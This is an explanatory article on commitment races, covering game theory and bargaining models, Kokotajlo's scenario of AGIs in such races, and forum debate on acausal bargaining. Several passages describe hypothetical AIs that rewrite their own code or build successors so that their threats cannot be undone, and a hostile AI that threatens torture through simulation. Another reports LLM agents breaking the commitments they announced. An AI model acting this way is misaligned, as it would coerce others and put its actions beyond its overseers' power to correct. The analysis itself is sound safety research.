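# Takeoff speed and the time AI agents have to reflect before making irreversible commitments

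## What is a commitment race, and what does "time to reflect" mean in one?

A commitment race is a situation in which each of several agents gains by binding itself to a course of action before the others do, so they all commit sooner than is best for the group. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some AI safety researchers worry that advanced AI systems could fall into such races, because an AI agent might be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, and might do so while its ideas about bargaining are still crude. Whether it would have time to think first depends on the pace of AI progress, how its rivals behave, and whether it can commit provisionally and leave the hard thinking for later. Nobody has yet observed a commitment race between advanced AIs, and most research on the subject is theory or informal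 argument.

### Chicken and the steering wheel

Two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed toward each other on a single-lane road. Each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. Game theorists call this Chicken, and the table gives one possible set of payoffs, with Ann's listed first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
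| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. If he is going to swerve, she does better by going straight (1 rather than 0). If he is going straight, she does better by swerving (−1 rather than −10). Leaving aside strategies that involve tossing a coin, the game therefore has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither driver gains by changing course alone. One favours Ann and the other Ben, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one will occur.

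Suppose Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out the window where Ben can see it. She can no longer swerve, so Ben has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for driving straight, and he swerves. Ann does better because she gave up her option to swerve.

Shouting "I won't swerve" would have helped Ann much less. Ben would have good reason to doubt her, because he knows she would rather swerve than crash if he goes straight. But with these payoffs, swerving is still his better choice if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she will go straight, and a worse crash would lower that threshold.

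*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that it will follow through. A textbook chapter, *Strategic moves and commitment*, adds that an effective commitment must be observable and irreversible. If Ben doesn't see Ann throw her steering wheel out of the window, he has no new reason to swerve, and Ann may die in the crash.

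People have used the device outside games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes how the Spanish conqueror Cortez burned the ships on which his small force had landed in Mexico. Otherwise, each soldier might have reasoned that the others were about to run, and so fled before they did.

Ann's move was unconditional, whereas a threat or promise binds an agent to do one thing if the other side does another. A conditional commitment can also depend on what others have committed to. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of US states that pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same pledge.

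The ability to make binding commitments can do good or harm. Treaties and contracts work because the parties can bind themselves. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that an assistant able to commit credibly is more likely to get its own way, which may leave other people worse off. Someone in Ben's position may experience that as coercion.

### The problem as Kokotajlo stated it

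If both drivers have Ann's idea and throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each gets −10. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this into a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability or better across most kinds of work. He says people had been thinking about the problem since 2009. He writes that "consequentialists" can get caught in races to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon sometimes end in disaster.

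He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. Such an agent ignores history, including whether an opponent created the present situation by behaving badly. It will threaten a victim it expects to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to credible threats itself unless it cares enough about its reputation. Among such agents, one that commits early can steer those that commit later, so each has an incentive to commit quickly.

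*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AGIs that each think for a little while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the limit. Many years later they meet, learn about each other and end up locked into all-out war.

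Both solutions are rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, each measured from what that party would get if the talks failed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks the best agreement in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

An invented example shows how the war starts. Suppose that both AIs gain nothing without a deal. The second AI gets 10 units as long as the first takes no more than 5. Each unit the first takes beyond 5 reduces the second's gain by two, so the second gets nothing when the first gets 10. The Nash solution gives 5 to the first AI and 10 to the second, because that split has the largest product, 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI 6⅔, two-thirds of its best possible result of 10.

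Suppose the first AI uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard of fairness and the second uses the Nash standard. The first asks for 6⅔, but the second counts any demand above 5 as bullying. The second asks for 10, but the first counts any demand above 6⅔ as bullying. Although each asks only for what it considers fair, each has committed to punishing the other.

Kokotajlo labelled the post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and did not present this as a forecast. He wrote that disastrous commitments were not necessarily the default outcome, but that the stakes justified much more thought. In 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about. The post has no formal model and no estimate of how likely such a war would be. It does show, for the narrow kind of agent it considers, that good intentions on both sides aren't enough to prevent one, since neither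 AI in the story set out to exploit anyone.

### Why software might bind itself more firmly than people do

People are bad at binding themselves because they can still change their minds after making a vow. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she could have credibly committed to anything she liked. He once resolved to be "updateless" from then on, which means always following the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, regardless of what one has learned since. He was later glad that he couldn't commit to it.

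A software agent might not. His phrase for the AGI case is "just alter the code!" An agent with access to its own program could replace the part that decides whether to carry out a threat with an instruction to carry it out. It could also build a successor with the vow written into its goals, hand over its resources and shut itself down.

An agent that can edit its own code once can usually do so again, so the change becomes irreversible when nobody who can still undo it wants to. An agent that has rewritten its values to include keeping the vow has no motive to restore the old version, even if it has a backup. If its developers have the backup and can still shut the agent down, they can reverse the change, but this would not undo anything the agent had already done to keep the vow, such as starting a war.

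Making a commitment more credible can make it harder to reverse. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses Perimeter to show that the automation that made the system a deterrent would also have left little chance to stop it once it was triggered. The survey warns that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI agents.

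In theory, software also gives agents a new way to prove that they have committed. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 introduced "program equilibrium", in which agents commit to source code and read each other's programs before they interact. It also notes that this can fail, because the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or the owner may change it after the inspection.

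How far this carries over to real AI systems is an open question. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalizes the theory in machine-checkable form and finds in its experiments that more transparency led to more cooperation, including collusion. But its agents are toy programs, and it leaves bridging the gap between them and large neural networks to future work. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that no rival can simply read through.

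An opponent can't infer much from a current model's announced intentions without knowing how that model behaves in the game being played. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language-model agents broke commitments they had announced in repeated games. Groups of agents running Meta's Llama broke an average of 10.1% of their commitments in a game about sharing a common resource, but 98.6% in the El Farol game, where going to a bar is worthwhile only if few others go. Claude agents in a public-goods game broke every commitment in the first round and 8% in the tenth.

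The reflection window is the period in which an agent could usefully think before binding itself. It opens when the agent becomes able to bind itself credibly and closes when waiting longer would leave it too much worse off. Given the results above, the window has probably not yet opened for agents that can commit only by announcing an intention.

### Three ways to be early

The time AI agents have to reflect may depend on takeoff speed, which is how quickly, in calendar time, AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months, and a slow one years. The term describes only how long the transition takes, not how smooth it is, so progress without any sudden jump could still complete it in a year.

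An agent's commitment can be early in calendar time, in thinking time, or in the order of learning. Thinking time is the amount of reasoning the agent did before committing. A fast machine can do a great deal of reasoning in a short period, while a slow or careless one can do almost none in a year. The order of learning is what the agent already knew about the others' commitments when it made its own. Three imaginary agents show how a commitment can be early by one measure and late by another.

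| Agent | Date of commitment | Reasoning done beforehand | Commitments it knew of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | ten years' worth | C's, which A predicted from C's published code |
| B | 1 June | one hour's worth | A's, which A had announced |
| C | 1 September | one year's worth | none |

A commits first by the calendar, and B commits most hastily, after an hour of thought. C comes first in the order of learning, because it chose without knowing about the other two, while A had taken C's future demand into account six months before C made it. If A is the kind of consequentialist Kokotajlo describes, it will have given in to C, even though C acted last.

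Kokotajlo uses "first" and "later" to refer to the order of learning, meaning which commitments an agent has learned about by the time it chooses. He warns that the words do not refer to clock time, which he calls a helpful metaphor. This is also how a race could be "acausal", meaning that agents influence one another through prediction or simulation without ever communicating.

### What there is to reflect about

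Reflection here means thinking that could change which commitment an agent wants to make. Checking the Nash solution to more decimal places would not have helped the two AIs in the story.

First, they needed a better idea of which demands are fair, and more computing power does not obviously provide one. The Nash rule is attractive because its answer stays the same when someone removes options that nobody was going to choose, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is attractive because a party whose opportunities improve never ends up with less. No rule can have both properties and also meet the other standard requirements, so an agent has to decide which property matters more, or how much disagreement on that point it will tolerate in others.

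It also has to consider who its counterparts might be. Each AI in the story prepared for bullies but overlooked the possibility of a decent agent with a different standard. Training could lead to the same oversight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of tactics could become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

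An AI may also need time to think of better options. Either AI could have vowed to punish only demands that exceed both standards, or to ask for an explanation before retaliating. In the numerical example, their demands would still have been incompatible, because 6⅔ and 10 add up to more than the deal can supply, but they would have haggled instead of fighting. Thinking of such a clause requires awareness growth, which means conceiving of something one had not considered at all, rather than learning whether a known possibility is true. An agent cannot easily judge how much more thinking this will take.

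## Why would an agent commit before it has finished thinking?

An agent that has not settled what a fair demand is, or who its rivals might be, has good reason to keep thinking. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers the objection that an intelligent agent would therefore foresee a disastrous commitment and choose a better one. He replies that such an agent does want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but that the advantage of committing early may lead it to act while it understands the dangers less well than people do now.

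He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a pot of money, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pot grow. Both would do well if they passed for a long time. But each would rather take the money one turn before the other does, and if both reason backward from the final turn, the first player takes the small pot at once.

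Economists have studied the same conflict for decades in wage talks, house sales and business investment. Their models don't include AI, but they help to show what an agent gains by waiting, what it loses by moving second, and which assumptions determine whether waiting is better.

### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain power over an opponent by giving up some freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows this, she has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she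 can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that culture, if the two sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He compared this to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which covers accidents that one party could still have prevented after the other no longer could. A negotiator who commits leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a breakdown.

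The buyer's trick works because he knows what the seller will accept. Suppose instead that she owes $17,000 on the house and cannot sell for less. A buyer who has already made the bet loses the house, though if he had asked a few more questions first, he would have paid $17,000 and come out $3,000 ahead. Schelling warned that a negotiator may take up an immovable position that the other side cannot meet. He also thought that when neither side knows the other's limit, both would soon be committing to positions while still trying to find out what the other could accept.

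### Why both sides may commit and end up with nothing

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave Schelling's argument its first formal model. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model with a small change to what happens if both sides give way. Two players divide a pie of size 1, and each announces a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than 1, the players have a deal. If not, each player privately learns its own penalty for backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and then chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

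When the players make their demands, they don't know what their cost of backing down will be. Each may demand a lot, hoping to be unable to back down while the other still can. Crawford showed that rational players can therefore fail to agree, and that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. In Dutta's version, if each player has a probability *q* of facing the high cost, there is always an equilibrium in which the probability that both get nothing is *q*². That is 9% when *q* is 0.3 and 81% when *q* is 0.9.

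Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007). They assumed that both negotiators know the size of the pie, know that the other is rational, and can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In the only symmetric equilibrium, they probably fail to agree. In two other equilibria, one party gets everything. In a 2008 article, Ellingsen and Miettinen assumed that each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever the size of the demand. Dutta reports that both parties then demand the whole pie.

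Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben would split a pie equally if neither had committed, and that an attempt to commit succeeds 80% of the time. Ben tries to commit to demanding the whole pie. If Ann doesn't try to commit, she gets half the pie when Ben's attempt fails, which is worth 0.1 on average. If she also tries to commit to demanding the whole pie, she gets all of it when she succeeds and he fails (worth 0.16) and half when both fail (0.02), for a total of 0.18. She does better by trying, and so does Ben. But when both try, 64% of the time both succeed and get nothing, while each would have had half the pie if neither had tried.

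Ann and Ben can't rely on each committing to half if committing has even a small drawback. Ann would get half anyway, so she has no reason to commit, and once she stops committing, Ben can demand everything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the 2008 result also depends on the assumption that the parties can attempt commitments only before talks begin.

The outcome depends on how firmly the parties can commit. Dutta found that the conflict can disappear if the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range and both sides learn the penalties almost exactly before they decide whether to give way. If they face the same penalty, they always agree. If their penalties are independent and tend to be high enough, there is an equilibrium in which each demands half, and no equilibrium ends in disagreement. This is because a greedier demand leaves the opponent less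 to gain from conceding and so more likely to hold out. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a greedier demand carries no such risk, because the size of a demand doesn't affect whether the opponent's commitment holds.

An AI that could make itself unable to back down would be closer to the models with the worst outcomes. It would hold out no matter how much a rival had offered, so the rival would gain nothing by moderating its demand after the AI had committed.

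Commitments do less damage when they wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) describes negotiators whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. They start with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, then agree, so they lose time but the conflict doesn't last. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse faster.

People in a laboratory experiment behaved better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, responders mostly committed to about half, although a purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros. When both could commit at once, both tended to choose an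 even split, and in the later rounds almost no money was lost.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. This is some reason to doubt that powerful agents would have to behave like the negotiators in the models. But the participants were dividing a small sum of cash, where an equal split is an obvious standard, and the two AIs in Kokotajlo's story shared no such standard.

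### What it costs to keep an option open

In these bargaining models, the parties cannot choose how long to think before making their demands. Investment economists have studied timing directly, and they say a firm has an "option to wait" if it can postpone an investment that it cannot undo.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build. In a year the firm will know whether the factory is worth $150 million or $70 million, and the two are equally likely. If the firm builds today, it expects to gain $10 million. If it waits, it builds only if the factory turns out to be worth $150 million, and expects to gain $25 million, ignoring interest. Learning more is worth the difference, $15 million. But if a rival would take the only suitable site in the meantime, the firm would gain nothing by waiting and should build today.

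*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. Adopting gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt earns more until the other follows, and each firm can see and respond to the other's actions. If one firm planned to adopt at the ideal moment, the other would gain by adopting just before it. This threat of pre-emption pushes the first adoption earlier, until adopting first is no more profitable overall than adopting second.

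This result does not always hold in markets with more than two firms. With two firms, if the gain from pre-empting a rival is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both adopt late, and this is the best outcome that treats them equally.

Steven Grenadier's 2002 model has become the standard argument that competition destroys the value of waiting. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) presents it with two firms that sell the same product, can add capacity in any amount at any time, and cannot sell that capacity later. Demand fluctuates randomly. Each firm waits until the product's price is high enough to justify expanding, and Grenadier found that competition lowers this trigger price until an investment barely pays for itself.

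If γ is the percentage by which the price falls when total output rises by 1%, a monopolist waits for a price 1/(1 − γ) times the trigger under perfect competition. With *n* equal firms, the multiple falls to 1/(1 − γ/*n*). When γ is 0.5, the multiple is 2 for a monopolist, 1.33 for two firms and 1.05 for ten.

This is weaker evidence about commitment races than it looks. A monopolist holds back because new capacity lowers the price of everything it already sells. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of that loss, so it holds back less for that reason, not to beat a rival. The firms in Grenadier's equilibrium never react to each other, because each fixes its whole investment plan at the start. Novy-Marx reports a critique by Back and Paulsen, who argue that the equilibrium breaks down once firms can respond to one another and pre-empt. They found that even a few such firms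 could end up investing as early as they would under perfect competition.

But Novy-Marx shows that this is one of several possible outcomes. His two firms can also settle into Grenadier's slower pattern, or even wait as long as a monopolist would, if each instantly punishes the other for expanding too soon. So competition can eliminate the value of waiting, but it won't necessarily.

### An illustration with numbers

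The following example applies Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning to an agent deciding how long to reflect. The payoffs are invented, and only the pattern matters.

Call a commitment sound if further thought would not have led the agent to regret it. Suppose that after reflecting for a time *t*, an agent makes a sound commitment with probability

*s* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time scale of reflection, which is longer for harder problems. The chance of a sound commitment is 63% after one *T*, 86% after two and 95% after three. The agent that commits first, the leader, gets 0.7 if its commitment is sound and −1 if it isn't. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.7*s* − (1 − *s*), or 1.7*s* − 1. The follower adapts to whatever the leader has done and gets 0.3 either way.

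An agent with no rival has no reason to hurry. It could wait until *s* reaches 0.99, at about 4.6*T*, and expect 0.68.

Now suppose two agents both plan to commit at that point, with a coin toss to decide which counts as the leader. Each expects about 0.49, the average of 0.68 and 0.3. An agent that commits slightly earlier gets almost 0.68 for certain, so each wants to go just before the other. This continues until leading is worth no more than following:

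1.7*s* − 1 = 0.3

At that point *s* is about 0.76 and *t* is about 1.45*T*. The agents have given up more than two-thirds of their thinking time, and the chance of an unsound commitment has risen from 1% to 24%. Each agent's expected payoff is only 0.3, so competing to go first has eliminated the gain from doing so.

An agreement to think for longer and then share the gains can break down. Suppose that two agents who both reflect fully will strike a deal worth 0.5 to each. Either can do better by committing first once 1.7*s* − 1 exceeds 0.5, which happens at about 2.1*T*. Each knows this about the other, so they undercut each other until they are back to committing at 1.45*T*. If a sound first commitment were worth 0.5 or less, neither would gain by committing first, and both could wait. This is Fudenberg and Tirole's exception for cases in which pre-emption gains little.

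So far, the leader's mistakes have not harmed the follower. That assumption fits a bad business investment better than a threat of war. Suppose instead that both agents lose 1 if the leader's commitment is unsound. The follower now gets 0.3 only if the commitment is sound, so it expects 0.3*s* − (1 − *s*), or 1.3*s* − 1. The leader still expects 1.7*s* − 1, which is higher whenever *s* is above zero. Each agent now always does better by moving first, so the time spent reflecting falls to zero.

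The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Follower's payoff if the leader's commitment is unsound | Chance that the commitment is sound | Time spent reflecting | Each agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.45*T* | 0.30 |
| 0 | 71% | 1.25*T* | 0.21 |
| −0.5 | 56% | 0.81*T* | −0.06 |
| −0.9 | 20% | 0.22*T* | −0.66 |
| −1 | 0% | 0 | −1.00 |

Agents here take less care when a mistake would hurt everyone, because an agent that holds back no longer escapes the damage. If its rival is about to make a dangerous commitment anyway, it may as well take the leader's chance of a larger prize. In the bottom three rows, both agents would prefer that nobody ever committed, but neither can bring that about alone.

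In the last row, real agents would still need some minimum time to react to each other, so the undercutting would stop a few reaction times after the start, almost regardless of how much thinking the problem required.

The example measures reflection only in multiples of *T*. It does not specify how long *T* is in calendar time or whether *T* is the same for all the agents. It also assumes that the agents see each other's commitments instantly.

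### Committing before seeing the other's commitment

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes a case without that assumption in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can lower its own.

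Schelling described the same trap seventy years earlier. He supposed that his "cross my heart" bargainers had to negotiate by letter, with each promise binding once signed. A bargainer who is about to sign cannot know whether the other has already signed something incompatible. Pre-emption makes incompatible commitments more likely because it pushes both agents to commit at nearly the same time. In the illustration above, both would be preparing to commit at about 1.45*T*.

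The fear of a collision also gives each agent a reason to hold back. Suppose the AIs split the resource equally if neither locks in a demand. If only one locks in, it gets 60% and the other accepts the remaining 40%. If both lock in, the clash destroys the resource. When each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will lock in, both choices have the same expected value. Locking in yields 60% with probability 0.8, or 48% on average. Holding back yields 40% with probability 0.2 and 50% with probability 0.8, which also averages 48%. There is therefore an equilibrium in which each locks in with probability 0.2, and they clash 4% of the time.

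If the demand is for 90%, each AI is much more tempted to lock in. In the corresponding equilibrium, each locks in with probability 0.8, they clash 64% of the time, and each gets only 18% of the resource on average. The game also has equilibria in which one AI reliably locks in and the other reliably holds back, but two AIs that have never communicated may have no way to settle which of them should hold back.

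Faster verification would help only if the agents wanted to use it. Schelling observed that a bargainer who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, since they cannot be deterred by a commitment they never hear about. If the other side knows this, it must give way or accept a stalemate. An AI could put itself in that position by ignoring its rival's messages until it had committed.

### Reputation, repeated dealings and doubtful credibility

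Most of these models treat the negotiation as a single event between two parties. If the parties expect to deal with others later, they may lose more by giving in than what is at stake in that negotiation. *The Commitment Races problem* accepts that this prospect usually restrains threats among people, because giving in to one bully would invite more bullying.

Kokotajlo doubts that the restraint would hold as well for AGIs. Their threats might be devastating enough to outweigh any concern for reputation, and an AGI might not believe that other powerful agents are around to exploit a show of weakness. He adds that committing early can be advantageous even in repeated games.

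Reputation can also make conflict worse. Schelling pointed out that a union bargaining with many employers can stake its reputation on a wage demand, because backing down in one negotiation would weaken it in all the others, whereas an employer that deals with only one union cannot do the same. Expecting future dealings may therefore discourage a victim from giving in, but it may also make the threat against the victim more credible.

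Moving first can bring less advantage when repeated dealings keep creating new things to compete for. In older models of investment, a firm could build early and permanently keep its rival small. Novy-Marx found that this works only if demand is fixed and certain and equipment never wears out. In a growing market, the smaller firm keeps investing to protect its share of future opportunities, so the leader cannot profitably shut it out. AIs that expected to bargain over new resources for a long time might similarly gain little from rushing to claim the first one. They might have more reason to rush if a single early bargain could settle control of everything that follows.

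Commitments are also often uncertain. The seller in Schelling's example could offer the third party a small payment to release the buyer from his bet. A negotiator can also persuade an opponent that a vaguely worded promise allows a concession. Schelling thought that in practice neither side can be sure how strong a commitment is, and this uncertainty reduces the reward for committing early.

In the first version of the illustration, suppose the follower heeds the leader's commitment only 80% of the time. When it ignores the commitment, the leader gets −1 and the follower still gets 0.3. Pre-emption now stops at about 3.1*T* instead of 1.45*T*, so doubt about whether the follower will heed the commitment more than doubles the time for reflection. If the follower would ignore the commitment 25% of the time, going first never yields more than going second, however long the leader has thought.

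## Is the deadline set by the clock or by what each agent learns?

Economic models of pre-emption place all firms on one timeline. A firm that builds in March is ahead of one that builds in June, and the later firm can see what the earlier one has done. In Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, agents don't share a timeline, and each gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, regardless of when they were made.

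There are three possible orders by the clock: Ann throws out her steering wheel first, Ben throws out his first, or they do it at the same moment. There are four cases if the order depends on what each of them knew when choosing: only Ann knew Ben's choice, only Ben knew Ann's, both knew, or neither did.

| | Ben chose without knowing Ann's choice | Ben knew Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chose without knowing Ben's choice** | both may go straight and crash | Ben gives way if Ann is going straight |
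| **Ann knew Ben's choice** | Ann gives way if Ben is going straight | each choice depends on the other, and the payoffs don't settle who gives way |

When neither knows the other's choice, both are early, and it doesn't help them if their decisions were a year apart.

Abram Demski's *Logical Time* (2018) gives an informal way to think about this ordering. A chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that the imagined game ends in defeat, and doesn't move it. The real game depends on the imagined one, so it comes later in "logical time", even though the imagined game was never played. An agent that tries to predict another is trying to be later in this sense. Demski points out that this may be unwise, because in Chicken a player in some sense wants to be earlier, and the better predictor may be the one that swerves.

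### The argument that there is no hurry

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit is especially strong in acausal bargaining, because many other agents are in effect observing an agent's thoughts and deciding what to do based on them. The agent can't bluff, and it always has an incentive to commit before thinking any longer.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from 12 April 2025, argues the opposite. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any person. According to the post, if learning about a rival makes an agent late, the agent can stay early by avoiding information about the rival.

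In the post's scenario, people in 2050 live safely with a friendly ASI and ask it to simulate other ways history might have gone. In half of the simulations, a hostile AI turns the Earth into paperclips. When they study this AI, they find that it is addressing them. It has worked out that some civilisations will simulate it, and threatens to simulate them in return and torture them unless they make paperclips. They inspect its code and see that it will follow through, so they comply.

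They made the mistake of looking before they had committed. If they had first committed never to concede to a threat, and to retaliate with half as much harm as anyone did to them, the hostile AI would have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

According to the post, an agent in this position has only two deadlines. It must commit before it reads and verifies another agent's commitment by simulating that agent. It must also commit before its decision has taken so much computation that no one else can simulate it, even with a galaxy-sized computer, because others can't respond to a commitment they can't read. An agent can think for a very long time without reaching either point.

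Thought experiments about commitment races often feature an agent so simple that anyone who thinks about it at all can see that bargaining is hopeless. The post compares such an agent to a rock with an ultimatum, and argues that real rocks have no power and that if more intelligent beings built a "rock" or turned themselves into one, the real negotiation would be with them. Those beings would know that others may refuse to look at the ultimatum until after making their own commitments, so they would want to demand something compatible with what others are likely to ask for, such as half.

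### Two demands for 51% of a pie

Agents that commit without looking may still make incompatible demands, which in Chicken means a crash. The post argues that most bargains are more forgiving because the parties can settle on something between swerving and going straight, as when they divide a pie.

Each agent commits to a share before seeing the other's commitment. If both ask for 49%, both get it, and they can use backup commitments to divide the remaining 2%. If both ask for 51%, each has left only 49% for the other, and each punishes the other. Each agent first destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every percentage point its own share falls short of 51%.

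Both agents start with half the pie, and the first step cuts each of them to 49%. Each is now two points short of its target, so each destroys one more point of the other's share, leaving 48%. The shortfall is now three points, which calls for another half a point of destruction, and so on through 47.5% and 47.25%. The final share *x* must satisfy

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*)

so *x* is 47. The agents can skip the rounds and go straight to that result. They asked for two points more than the whole pie, and six points of it are gone.

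The second step is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent that faces a demand for 51% gets 49% even if it asks for 70%, so it loses nothing by asking for 70% and gains if the other agent turns out to want only 30%. When both agents use the full rule, if one demands 70% and the other 51%, the first gets 28% and the second only 9%.

For every percentage point that both agents demand above 50%, each loses three points from an even split. Under this rule, the two AIs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, which each demanded 60% of a resource, would get 20% each, and two agents that each demanded two-thirds would get nothing.

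The post predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. But its argument also requires that they not imagine each other accurately enough to come under each other's influence, and it doesn't explain how both could be true.

### The flaw the author conceded

The author noticed this difficulty almost at once. In a note dated 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because it assumed that both sides could finish choosing their commitments without "accidentally" imagining each other too well. By 16 April the author had found another problem and called it "potentially fatal".

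Suppose an agent has resolved to refuse unfair demands, even when refusing leaves it with nothing. It considers adding an exception for any rival that committed to an unfair demand before the rival realised that others would make such an exception. If such a rival has committed to taking 90%, the agent can accept 10% instead of getting nothing. The exception doesn't seem to encourage unfair commitments, because it excludes any rival that committed in order to benefit from it.

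If careful agents reason this way, an agent that commits to a greedy demand in complete ignorance does better than one that thinks first. An agent can't deliberately seek this advantage, because seeking it means the agent is no longer completely ignorant. But an agent with only a vague suspicion of how others would respond may have a reason to stop thinking before it knows. Agents would then be racing to commit again, but before they learn too much rather than before a particular date.

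Another forum user had offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes whoever decided to create the rock. If unfair negotiators often disguised themselves as innocent rocks, others would suspect and refuse every rock, so the disguise would stop working. For this to deter a rival, the rival's choice has to depend on whether the agent would refuse, even if the rival is too simple to simulate the agent. This seemed impossible to the author at first, but the author then allowed that a complex mind might make decisions using simpler procedures that a simpler mind could imagine.

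The author came to think this account might be better than the original, but became less certain that commitment races resolve fairly at all. The pie rule still has a role, though a smaller one. If two agents have already raced and their demands overlap slightly, it keeps the overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Is a blindfold a way out of the race?

A reader commenting on *The Commitment Races problem* had already objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side finds out about it, and that the other side can choose not to. In Chicken, Ann can wear a blindfold so that she won't see Ben throw out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. The reader suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, so that a blindfolded driver could still avoid some crashes.

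Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. If Ben knows that Ann's scanner will show her he hasn't swerved, he can keep going and leave her to swerve. The reader answered that Ben gains nothing by going without a scanner unless Ann knows he has none. The reader added that in acausal bargaining, either side can cut off communication completely by declining to simulate the other.

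Kokotajlo answered that this cuts off communication in only one direction. If Ann doesn't simulate Ben, she can't see him, but he can still see her. She has committed to acting on her prior beliefs, in the hope that he will notice and adapt. Suppose she believes that most drivers give way to a blindfolded opponent. She will drive straight ahead, and if Ben knows this, he will swerve, just as he would if she had thrown away her steering wheel.

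If both drivers wear blindfolds, the result depends on what each believed beforehand. With the payoffs used earlier, they crash if each is more than 90% sure that the other will swerve. The game also has an equilibrium in which each goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash 1% of the time, but blindfolded drivers cannot check whether they are in it.

The blindfold removes one reason to hurry, because a driver who will never see the other throw out their steering wheel doesn't need to throw hers out first. But she needs a good estimate of how the other driver behaves, and the blindfold makes that harder to get.

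### Thinking without thinking about rivals

Kokotajlo suggests how an agent could use this kind of ignorance to gain time. An agent that fixes its policy too early may choose a stupid or crazy one, but if it reasons for too long first, it may learn about rivals who were counting on it to find out about them and give in. He proposes a small, cautious self-modification. The agent keeps reasoning, but it avoids thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found and adopted a way of bargaining with good properties. He thinks things may mostly work out if agents are smart enough to do this before they stumble on too much information about each other.

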